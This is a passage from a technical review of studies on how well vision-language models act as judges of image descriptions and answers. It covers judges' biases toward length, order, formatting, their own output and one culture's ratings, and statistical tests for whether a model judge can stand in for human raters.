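
Even with an anchor, GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the misleading pairs. Sometimes the anchor was wrong. When one answer said a TikTok performer had 5,200 million likes and a longer one said 5.2 million, GPT-4o put the false figure in the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. In another case, the anchor was accurate, but GPT-4o still chose the more detailed, worse answer. The team also had GPT-5 rate correctness, and it scored the anchors higher than the original answers. This is weak support, since an anchor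 combines the details of two answers and GPT-5 may also favour more detailed text.

BIRCH is also limited for image descriptions because its anchor starts from what the candidates mention, so it is unlikely to reveal something important that both leave out. The judge in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) works in an order that could help. It first writes down what it observes in the images, then lists the claims in each answer and checks them against those observations. Prompting Qwen3-VL-30B to do this, without any training, raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 cases, so the second gain could easily be chance.

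### Newer judges

Zou and colleagues tested no judges newer than 2025. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on newer ones. It covers 14 judges. Each judge receives an image, a question and one answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The team then adds an explanation that supports the answer and changes nothing else, which isolates the effect of added text better than comparing two naturally different answers. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations for 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that judges rejected.

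| Judge | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, explained | Correct answers, no explanation | Correct answers, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

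On average, judges accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones when an ordinary explanation was added. Their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the loss in error detection. Generic explanations with no details about the image made judges slightly stricter, so extra words alone do not produce the effect, and the explanation has to support the particular answer.

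Results for current commercial judges are mixed. The rate at which open models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points, while for four of the six commercial judges it fell by 4 to 8 points when the answers came with a plain explanation. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a second dataset. The test had 96 wrong answers, so GPT-5.4's drop of 8.3 points amounts to eight verdicts. Informativeness bias may therefore be weaker in the best recent judges, but the test used single answers and doesn't measure the size of the bias in pairwise comparisons.

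The judges here also accepted some wrong answers to questions they could usually get right. They answered 93% of 70 easy questions correctly, but rejected 84% of the wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a deliberately persuasive argument. Telling judges to decide conservatively or to solve the question first helped on average, but the effect varied widely. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one.

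### High scores with little cited evidence

A judge's written reasons offer another way to look for scores that don't rest on the image. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, had six small open models score how well portraits of fantasy characters matched their descriptions. The descriptions ran to 150 to 250 words, and an image generator had drawn a portrait from each of 173,810 of them. The judge gave a score from 0 to 100 and a reason of under 40 words. Software then extracted key phrases from the description, such as "long silver hair", and searched the reason for them. The team combined the results in what they call the Bluffing Coefficient:

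B = S / 100 − R⁺ + R⁻

S is the score, R⁺ is the share of key phrases confirmed in the reason, and R⁻ is the share listed there as missing. Distinctive phrases count for more. A judge that gives 90 and confirms 40% of the phrases gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Shah and colleagues interpret a value near zero as a sign that the score is well founded and a positive value as a sign that it is inflated.

That interpretation is doubtful. Nobody can mention most of a 200-word description in 40 words, so even a careful judge will tend to get a positive value. The formula also penalises honest criticism. A judge that gives a bad match a score of 20, confirms 10% of the phrases and reports 30% as missing gets 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, close to the 0.43 average of the worst model in the study.

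A simpler and more useful measure from the same study counts scores of 70 or more whose reasons confirm less than 30% of the key phrases. Shah and colleagues call these scores sycophantic, although the word usually refers to flattering a user. These scores made up 22.3% of those from the 450-million-parameter LFM2-VL and 6.0% of those from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. The rate had a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of model size across the six models, but only −0.71 without LFM2-VL, which could be due to chance with five models.

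Neither measure checks the reasons against the portrait, so a judge could repeat phrases from the description without looking at it and still appear well grounded. The human validation doesn't resolve this, because the two experts worked from the description, the score and the reason. They reviewed 10,000 classifications and gave the same response in 92% of cases (kappa 0.74), but this measures only their agreement with each other.

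The cases on which the models disagreed most are better evidence. In one, the description was of a 12-foot figure in flowing garments adorned with nature, but the portrait showed a person in modern formal clothes. Qwen2-VL gave the pair 100, LFM2-VL gave it 95 and Gemma 3 gave it 75, while the other three models gave it 0. One of those three, Phi-3.5-Vision, has a higher rate of supposedly sycophantic scores than Qwen2-VL (12.0% against 10.5%), so a developer who chose between them by that rate would pick Qwen2-VL, despite its score of 100 for this mismatch.

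## Effects of order, length, authorship and culture on model judges

A judge's verdict can also depend on features unrelated to quality, such as which of two descriptions comes first or which model wrote it. Researchers measure the effect of a feature by changing only that feature and recording how the verdict changes. These features influence people too. If people choose the longer of two equally good texts 57% of the time and a judge does so 80% of the time, only the 23-point difference counts as disagreement with people. Few studies collect the human figures needed to calculate this difference.

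### Order

Researchers usually test for order effects by showing a judge the same two texts twice, in opposite orders. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran this test on small open models that compared pairs of chart captions and pairs of answers to questions about charts. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 35.8% of cases for Qwen2-VL-7B, 39.6% for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 71.9% for Qwen2-VL-2B. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in about half of cases. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran a similar test on five VLM judges with 200 pairs of answers about images, and again some judges were much more sensitive to order than others.

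Large commercial models may have less position bias. Soumik (2026) studied text-only judges in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the chart study. Five models from 2024 and 2025 were given pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than four percentage points. But a judge can easily declare a tie between identical texts, so this test can miss a bias that appears when two different texts are close in quality.

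Answer order seems to affect people less than it affects model judges. In *Flex-Judge* (2025), human raters leaned less toward the first or second answer than the paper's own model judges did, and they declared more ties. Most of the order effect in model judges therefore counts as disagreement with people.

The standard remedy for order effects is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. On ordinary chat answers, this raised agreement between Soumik's five judges and people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On harder pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by as much as 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. The remedy suits comparisons where a tie is a reasonable answer, but not those meant to detect a definite error.

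### Length and formatting

Lee, Park and Im tested for a preference for length by padding answers by hand with redundant sentences. Their five judges were even more vulnerable to padding than to order. In *VIABLE*, however, the two commercial judges rarely preferred a padded answer, while several open models often did.

In the chart study, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed most with the reference verdicts (77% to 80%, depending on the dataset) but also had the highest length bias, at 76.4 compared with 21.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B. This figure seems to be the percentage of a judge's wrong choices that went to the longer answer, where "wrong" means different from the reference verdict given by GPT-4o or LLaVA-Critic-70B. If those two models favour long answers, a judge without that preference will seem to err toward short ones, so a low figure does not prove neutrality. The reference models were also not a close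 substitute for people, since the scores two of the researchers gave to 100 answers differed from the models' by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

Soumik avoided this problem by building pairs that should be ties. A model expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by 12 points. Claude's margin was only six pairs out of 50, so its preference for the shorter version could be chance, but it clearly didn't share the Llama and Gemini models' bias toward longer answers. When the shorter answer had been cut off and the longer one was complete, each of the five judges chose the complete one in at least 88% of pairs. None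 of the remedies Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every model.

Formatting had a larger effect. Given the same content with and without markdown (simple markup for headings and bullet points), four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 40 to 76 points. Human figures are available for this bias, but only from two annotators and 30 pairs. The annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. People therefore do not share most of those four judges' preference for formatting. Claude Sonnet 4's margin fell from 68 points to 49 when it reasoned step by step before judging. Developers comparing captioning models can avoid the problem by stripping the formatting before judging.

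People partly share model judges' preference for longer descriptions. CapArena's annotators chose the longer description more often than not, despite guidelines against rewarding length for its own sake. Longer descriptions often convey more, so some of this preference is reasonable. The preference also overlaps with the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues measured.

### Missing and mismatched inputs

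A judge can also go wrong by grading without one of the things it needs. The main part of *MM-JudgeBias* tests whether 26 judges use the question, the image and the answer together. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one or more of the inputs has been removed or replaced. Lee, Park and Im had 12 people check that the questions could not be answered without the image, so the score should fall when the image disappears. With y for the first score and ŷ for the second, they measure the fall as

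(y − ŷ) / (y − 1),

counting any rise as zero. The result is 1 if the score drops to the minimum and 0 if it does not drop at all. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25. The table shows averages for some of the judges, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
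| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Almost every judge penalised answers that belonged to a different question, which can be detected from the text alone. Far fewer penalised answers when the image was black or showed something else. GPT-5.1, though a strong model, did poorly on both image tests, while Gemini 3 Pro did well on both. Larger models were not reliably better either, since LLaVA-Critic-72B scored lower overall than the 7-billion-parameter version.

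In one case, a photograph of elephants replaced the financial report a question was about. The judge identified the image as unrelated but disregarded the mismatch and graded the answer on its internal consistency. Some judges may treat a missing image as a mistake in the test and grade the answer leniently. To check this, Lee, Park and Im allowed three judges to reply that they could not assess the answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 87% of cases when both inputs were missing and in 52% when only the question was missing, but in only 9% when the image was black and 4% when it was unrelated. Having no way to decline therefore explains some of the failures with missing questions, but few of those with black or unrelated images. No human raters took the test, but a careful person would presumably decline to grade an image description if the image shown were black.

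The benchmark also makes changes that should not affect the score, such as altering an image's colours or writing words from the question on it. Scores moved by about 9% to 17% of the largest possible change, depending on the test. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the supposedly harmless changes include mirroring, which can make a correct "on the left" false, and because many judges' scores vary by about a point even when they repeat exactly the same task.

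Instructions can make a model judge more sensitive to missing and mismatched images. When a prompt told GPT-5 mini to list its criteria and inspect each input in turn, its scores fell by an average of 0.37 instead of 0.11 for black images, and by 0.40 instead of 0.18 for unrelated ones. But its reaction to unrelated questions weakened from nearly 1.00 to 0.85, and its scores became slightly less stable under harmless changes.

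### Favouring captions by the same model or family

Model judges often give higher scores to their own output, as they did in *MM-JudgeBias* and *VIABLE*, but that output may simply be better. To measure this bias, researchers have to control for the quality of the output.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, devised a way to do so. Twelve models from 2023 to 2025 each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. All 12 then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human reference captions and once without. The average scores form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. The method adjusts this table in two steps:

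1. Within each column, it subtracts the judge's average and divides by the judge's spread (the standard deviation). This removes differences between strict and lenient judges.
2. Within each row, it does the same with the adjusted scores for one writer. This removes the quality of the writer's captions, as far as the 12 judges agree on it.

Suppose that, after the first step, one model's captions average 0.5 across the judges, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model gives its own captions 0.9, the second step turns this into (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2, which means its score is two standard deviations above the judges' average.

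All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, both with and without references. If models did not tend to favour themselves, 12 positive scores would be about as likely as 12 coin tosses all landing heads, or 1 in 4,096. Without references, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, at 3.03, followed by DeepSeek-VL2 at 2.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. References had no consistent effect. They lowered GPT-4o's score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini's to 2.64.

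These scores measure how far a model departs from the other judges, not how many points it adds when grading its own captions. With 12 judges the highest possible score is about 3.3, and even a small favour can score near that if the other judges agree closely. An outlier among the other judges can also make favour harder to detect by widening the spread. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 0.49 with references, mainly because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so harshly, and it scored 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 was excluded.

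The models also favoured captions from related models. Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use language models from the Qwen family, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another's captions were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its own line, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30), which reuse parts of its training material or data derived from it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but outsiders can't determine why because OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data.

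Koyama and colleagues suspect that a model gives high scores to text to which it assigns high probability, including its own. One of their examples suggests another reason a model might favor its own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, then gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their averages. Gemini may have misread the picture in the same way when captioning and when judging. If so, telling it to be impartial would not help, but using a judge with different visual weaknesses might.

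Pooling several judges is one way to get that variety. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2, with weights fitted to human ratings. The pool gave InternVL2.5's captions 0.34, compared with the 3.03 InternVL2.5 gave them itself, and gave GPT-4o's captions 0.23, compared with GPT-4o's own 1.08. It overcorrected for LLaVA-OneVision, marking its captions down (−0.90). The pool also gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions 0.67, although that model wasn't a member. Two of the five members are built on Qwen language models, so a pool may need members from different families.

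Pooling hardly changed agreement with people. On the Nebula collection of rated captions, Kendall's tau-b was 0.564 for the pool and 0.561 for GPT-4o alone, and on Flickr8K-Expert the pool did slightly worse (0.590 against 0.615). Favouritism thus seems to cause only a small part of the disagreement between judges and people about individual captions. It matters more in a ranking of models, where a small advantage on every caption adds up. Human raters who wrote none of the captions have none of their own to favour, so all of this bias adds to the disagreement with them. But nobody collected human ratings of the 54,000 captions, so "quality" in this study means the average rating from 12 models, including any bias they share.

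### Strict and lenient judges

The first step of that method is necessary because judges differ greatly in strictness. Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, had three OpenAI models grade the same 762 image descriptions, written by a small model from Nvidia. The judges compared each description with texts that people had written about the image. They gave ratings for accuracy, completeness and invented content, from which a formula calculated an overall score:

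0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × completeness − penalty for invented content,

with negative results set to zero. They also graded by checklist, first with questions they had written themselves and then with one set from Gemini 2.5 Pro. All figures are averages out of 100.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 64.0 | 58.6 | 17.8 |
| Penalty for invented content | 15.0 | 18.6 | 54.1 |
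| Checklist, own questions | 68.8 | 67.1 | 59.0 |
| Checklist, shared questions | 72.8 | 69.5 | 64.8 |

The judges' overall scores differ by up to 46 points, mostly because of the penalty for unsupported details. Abdoli and colleagues call GPT-5 inconsistent and extremely conservative, but it may have applied their instructions more literally than the other judges did. The instructions counted any detail missing from the human texts as unsupported, and those texts were short, so a longer description could lose points for true details. The gap shrinks to 10 points when each judge answers its own specific questions and to 8 when all the judges answer the same set, so most of the difference comes from how they interpret a broad instruction.

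GPT-4o mini's overall scores barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the 762 descriptions. A judge that gives everything about 64 can't tell good descriptions from bad, though Abdoli and colleagues present the low variation as exceptional consistency. One photograph showed a stone between two footprints in the desert, but its description called the stone driftwood and the desert a beach. GPT-5 gave the description 0, GPT-4o gave it 52 and GPT-4o mini gave it 64. This strengthens the suspicion that cautious scoring helped GPT-4o mini come first among the models in the audio description study.

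Human raters also differ in strictness, as the teachers in Sightation did. The comparison of the three OpenAI models included no human scores, so it can't show which model was closest to people. It does show that a threshold such as "discard anything below 50" would have very different effects depending on the judge.

### Raters from two cultures

Even a well-calibrated judge can match only one group when groups disagree. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 626 items, each pairing an image with a question that calls for an opinion on a five-point scale. The judges rated these pairs, not descriptions. Half the images show American food, fashion and architecture, and half show mainland Chinese equivalents. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store meals with low quality, while in China convenience stores sell fresh prepared food.

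Five US and five Chinese annotators rated every item. Agreement was high within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the US group and 0.74 for the Chinese group. Between the groups, the correlation was −0.12 and the average gap was 1.77 points. Lee and colleagues selected items likely to divide the groups, so these figures don't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree about ordinary pictures. The two groups agreed on which culture each image belonged to but differed in their opinions of what they saw.

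Six judges from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, rated the same items. They gave too few low scores. On the 213 items that US annotators rated 2 or below, only 10% to 24% of a judge's ratings were that low. The judges' ratings also leaned toward those of annotators from the image's own country. On Chinese images, they were on average 1.83 points from the US ratings but only 0.94 from the Chinese ones. On American images, they were slightly closer to the US ratings (0.87 against 1.10).

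The judges' avoidance of low scores could produce much of their apparent cultural lean. Suppose US annotators give a Chinese dish 1.5 and Chinese annotators give it 4. A judge that gives almost everything 3.5 is two points from the US annotators and half a point from the Chinese ones, even if it has no cultural lean. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding low scores automatically favours the more generous group, which on Chinese images was usually the Chinese one. They argue that a separate lean remains, because it persisted when they told the judges to answer as an American.

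They measured this on a scale where −1 is the Chinese consensus and 1 is the US consensus. For Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35 over all the prompts and −0.20 when playing the role of Americans, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint. But the judges still avoided low scores in the American role. Even with the most effective version of the role, only 22% to 27% of their ratings were 2 or below on the items that US annotators had rated that low. The remaining lean toward the Chinese consensus could therefore still come largely from generous scoring.

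Roles helped overall. When the role matched the culture of the image, the judges' average distance from that culture's annotators was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it did not. Showing the judges five rated examples, one for each score, moved them further from the US consensus on Chinese images, to between −0.40 and −0.44, even when US annotators had supplied the example ratings. With these examples, the judges gave more 5s but no more low scores. The country of the model's developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

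For image descriptions, such divisions are more likely to affect ratings of usefulness and emphasis than of factuality, since people from both countries can agree on what a sign says. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. The same advice applies to sighted and blind readers, because an average over both groups could hide the fact that a judge agrees with only one.

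## Statistical tests of whether a judge can stand in for human raters

Researchers often justify using a model as a judge by citing one agreement figure from a small comparison with human raters. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of odd images, such as a wolf howling at the sun, for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. They paired each image with a sentence to complete and two sets of endings, one that fitted common knowledge ("moon") and one that fitted the image ("sun"). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the endings for grammar and for how well they fitted. Two graduate students rated 20 of the items to check the models' ratings.

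Exact agreement between the judges and the students ranged from 35% to 70%. On a 1-to-5 scale of how well the endings fitted, exact agreement was 35% for the common-knowledge endings and 65% for the endings based on the image. These two figures rose to 85% and 100% when scores within one point of each other counted as agreement.

With 20 items, 35% means seven matches, and the true rate could be from about 15% to 59%. Agreement within one point is also easy to reach. The judges' average scores for fit were 4.4 and 4.7, and if people scored as generously, a judge that always answered 4 would nearly always be within a point of them. Ortu and colleagues averaged the two students' ratings before the comparison and don't report how often the students agreed with each other, so there is no human agreement rate to compare the judges' figures with. Even a precise figure of 65% would not show whether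 the judge is good enough to replace a person.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, ACL 2025) presents a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can stand in for human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and that rater match the remaining raters. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

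For scores on a scale, the distance between a score a and the ratings h_k of the m − 1 remaining raters is

√( Σ_{k≠j} (a − h_k)² / (m − 1) ),

where j is the rater left out. Suppose raters A, B and C give a description 5, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. With A left out, the judge's distance from the others is 0 and A's is 1, so the judge is closer. With B left out, the judge and B tie because they gave the same score, and the same happens with C.

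Over all the items, ρ_judge is the share on which the judge is at least as close as rater j, and ρ_rater is the share on which rater j is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge beats the rater if the data reject the hypothesis that

ρ_judge ≤ ρ_rater − ε.

The margin ε allows for the judge's lower cost, so a judge can win despite being slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. To test the hypothesis, they give each item a value D of 1 if only the rater is closer, −1 if only the judge is closer, and 0 for a tie. With D̄ for the average, s for the standard deviation and n for the number of items,

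t = (D̄ − ε) / (s / √n),

and a strongly negative t favours the judge.

Running one test per rater makes a lucky win more likely. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

The judge beats the rater with the last p-value below its own threshold and every rater listed before that one. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the raters. The table shows an invented example with 100 items, three crowd workers and a margin of 0.1.

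| Rater left out | Judge closer | Rater closer | Tied | ρ_judge | ρ_rater | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 12 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 64 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 66 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.027 |

The judge passes because it beats two of the three raters, A and B. Without the margin, it would beat none of them, since even the p-value for A would rise to 0.04. It would also beat none of them with the same proportions but only 30 items, so a judge that fails on a small sample may still be as good as the raters.

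The margin also strongly affects test results on real data. Almost every model that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

Ties create a more serious problem when most items deserve the same score, as is common with image descriptions. In one set of text summaries, 89% had a majority rating of 5. A judge that always answers 5 will tie or win on those items. Even if the human rater were closer on all of the remaining 11%, the rater's lead would be only 0.11, well within the expert margin of 0.2, and the judge would pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving more weight to items with rare ratings.

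### Results on images

Two of the ten datasets in the study involve images. In one, six undergraduates scored photographs of skin lesions on five features, such as asymmetry and the number of colours. In the other, 50 crowd workers wrote short descriptions of tangrams, which are figures made of geometric pieces. The models also described the tangrams, and software measured how similar each description was to those written by the other people.

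| Model | Lesions: correlation with people | Lesions: share of raters beaten | Tangrams: share of writers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 67% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 17% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% | 20% |

Two of the four models passed the test on lesions. The four models' correlations with people differ by only 0.06, yet one model beat every student and another beat none, so correlation is a poor guide to whether a model will pass. All four passed on colour-related features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

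Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on tangrams, and its result depended on the software that measured similarity. Calderon and colleagues tried four programs. Gemini beat 66% and 62% of the writers with two of them, but 42% and 32% with the other two. People don't grade descriptions in either dataset, so these results show how the test works with images, not whether a judge can replace caption raters.

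### When different people rate different items

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with named individuals who have rated many of the same items. Large caption collections seldom have such raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), a successor to the test, removes this requirement.

Their procedure draws a random sample of items, picks three human ratings for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement among raters. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and calculates alpha again. After 300 such draws, the judge passes if

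(α_mixed − α_human) + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > 0

in about 95% of them. In other words, swapping in the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%.

One of the 20 datasets was Flickr8K-Expert, the collection of short captions on which several trained metrics had matched a GPT-4o judge. None of the ten judges passed on this dataset with the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Human agreement was 0.87. The closest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowered it to 0.85, which raised disagreement by about 15%, from 0.13 to 0.15. Two versions of GPT-5.6 lowered agreement to 0.83.

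The standard is strict here because the human raters agreed closely. If their agreement had been 0.4, about the level Koyama and colleagues found in other caption collections, the test would have allowed a fall of 0.06. Passing means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In two of their datasets of image comparisons, human agreement was only 0.12.

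There is some evidence that the test picks out the right models. On a set of small photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of these passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all the datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the judge, so passing on one kind of description is weak evidence that a judge would pass on another.

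### Turning a score into an interval

A judge that passes can still be far off on a particular description. Kumar and colleagues addressed this in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* with conformal prediction, a method that turns a single score into a range. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. A formula predicts the human score from the probabilities that the judge gave to the digits 1 to 5.
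2. The developer applies the formula to n other items that people have scored and records the size of each error.
3. For 90% coverage, the developer takes the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new item with a predicted score of ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 scored items, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.5 points and the prediction for a new description is 3.2, the interval runs from 1.7 to 4.7. At least 90% of such intervals should contain the human score. Kumar and colleagues mainly used a more elaborate version that estimates how likely each human score is, so the interval's width can vary from item to item.

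On their benchmark of 5,717 answers about images, the intervals covered, on average, most of the four-point range from 1 to 5. The average width was 2.85 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 3.13 for Phi-4. A fixed interval from 2 to 5 would have done about as well without any judge. It is 3 points wide and contains 89% of the human scores, because people gave only 641 answers a 1.

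The judges' average errors were small because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. All three judges scored the worst answers too high, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and the best answers too low, by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

### Ranking against scoring

Interval widths varied considerably by task. The table gives figures for LLaVA-Critic on some of the 14 tasks and on Polaris, a separate collection of 8,726 captions.

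| Task | Correlation with human scores | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris captions | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Aesthetic quality (AesBench) | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| Wikipedia images (WIT) | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.36 | 2.43 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.51 | 3.08 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 0.41 | 3.50 |

Charts had the highest correlation of the 14 tasks but wide intervals, while Wikipedia images had a low correlation and fairly narrow intervals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can put answers in roughly the right order without giving reliable scores, and they recommend pairwise comparison where intervals are wide. But part of the contrast may come from the human scores. If people give nearly every answer in a task a 3 or a 4, the intervals will be narrow and the correlation probably low, however good the judge is.

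Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrow Polaris intervals to a well-defined task and to scores averaged over several raters. The choice of judge mattered at least as much. On a sample of 924 Polaris captions, Phi-4 had a correlation of only 0.13 and intervals 3.6 points wide. LLaVA-Critic was trained for judging, but it also benefited from many easy cases. It gave the exact human score to 99.6% of the captions that people rated 1, but to no more than 64% at any other level. It matched the human score on 81% of captions overall, which is possible only if nearly half of them or more were rated 1. It was much less precise with good captions, giving a 4 to 64% of those that people rated 5.

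### What the coverage guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires exchangeability: the calibration items and the new items, along with their human scores, must be as alike as if someone had shuffled them together before separating them. A developer breaks this assumption by calibrating a judge on captions from 2023 models and then using it to grade captions from a 2026 model, by calibrating on photographs and grading diagrams, or by calibrating on students' scores to predict those of blind readers.

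Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all items. On Polaris, the intervals contained the human score for 98% of the captions that LLaVA-Critic scored exactly right, but for only 58% of those it got wrong by one point. On the benchmark of answers about images, they contained the human score for 53% of the answers that people rated 1. Adjusting the intervals to whole scores raised the 58% to 99% and the 53% to 89%, but also widened the intervals.

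When Kumar and colleagues calibrated easy, medium and hard tasks separately, the intervals for easy tasks became 17% narrower and coverage on hard tasks improved slightly. However, each group then needs its own human scores. Coverage stayed close to 90% with about 1,700 scored answers for calibration, still far more than most validation studies collect.

### Agreement among judges

Agreement between two judges is much easier to measure than agreement with people, so researchers sometimes offer it as evidence of reliability. Ortu and colleagues did this, but their own figures show why it is risky. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same score for fit to 69.5% of the common-knowledge endings but matched the students on only 35%. For endings based on the image, they agreed with each other on 80.2% and with the students on 65%. The comparison is rough because the judges' agreement covers the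 whole dataset, while the students rated only 20 items. The 15-point gap for image-based endings could be due to chance, but the 35-point gap for common-knowledge endings is too large for that.

Judges can agree because they share a bias. The three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested all scored bad answers too high, so averaging their scores would not remove the error. The intervals were wider when the prediction formula used the probabilities from all three judges (3.14 points) than when it used only Gemini's (2.85 points).

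Ties are another source of shared error. Suppose people call 50 of 100 pairs of descriptions equally good, while three judges always pick a winner and nearly always pick the same one. The judges agree with each other almost perfectly but match people on at most half of the pairs. In *Flex-Judge*, human raters did declare more ties than the model judges.

Dropping tied pairs before calculating agreement would hide a judge's failure to call ties where human raters do. Leaving out one rater at a time and comparing both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters can reveal it, because a rater who calls ties will match the others on many pairs where the judge does not.

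### The choice of human raters

All these methods measure a judge against a particular group of people. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. Conformal intervals likewise predict the scores the calibration raters would give, including their biases. The item response analysis of audio description has the same limit because its standard came from three sighted experts.

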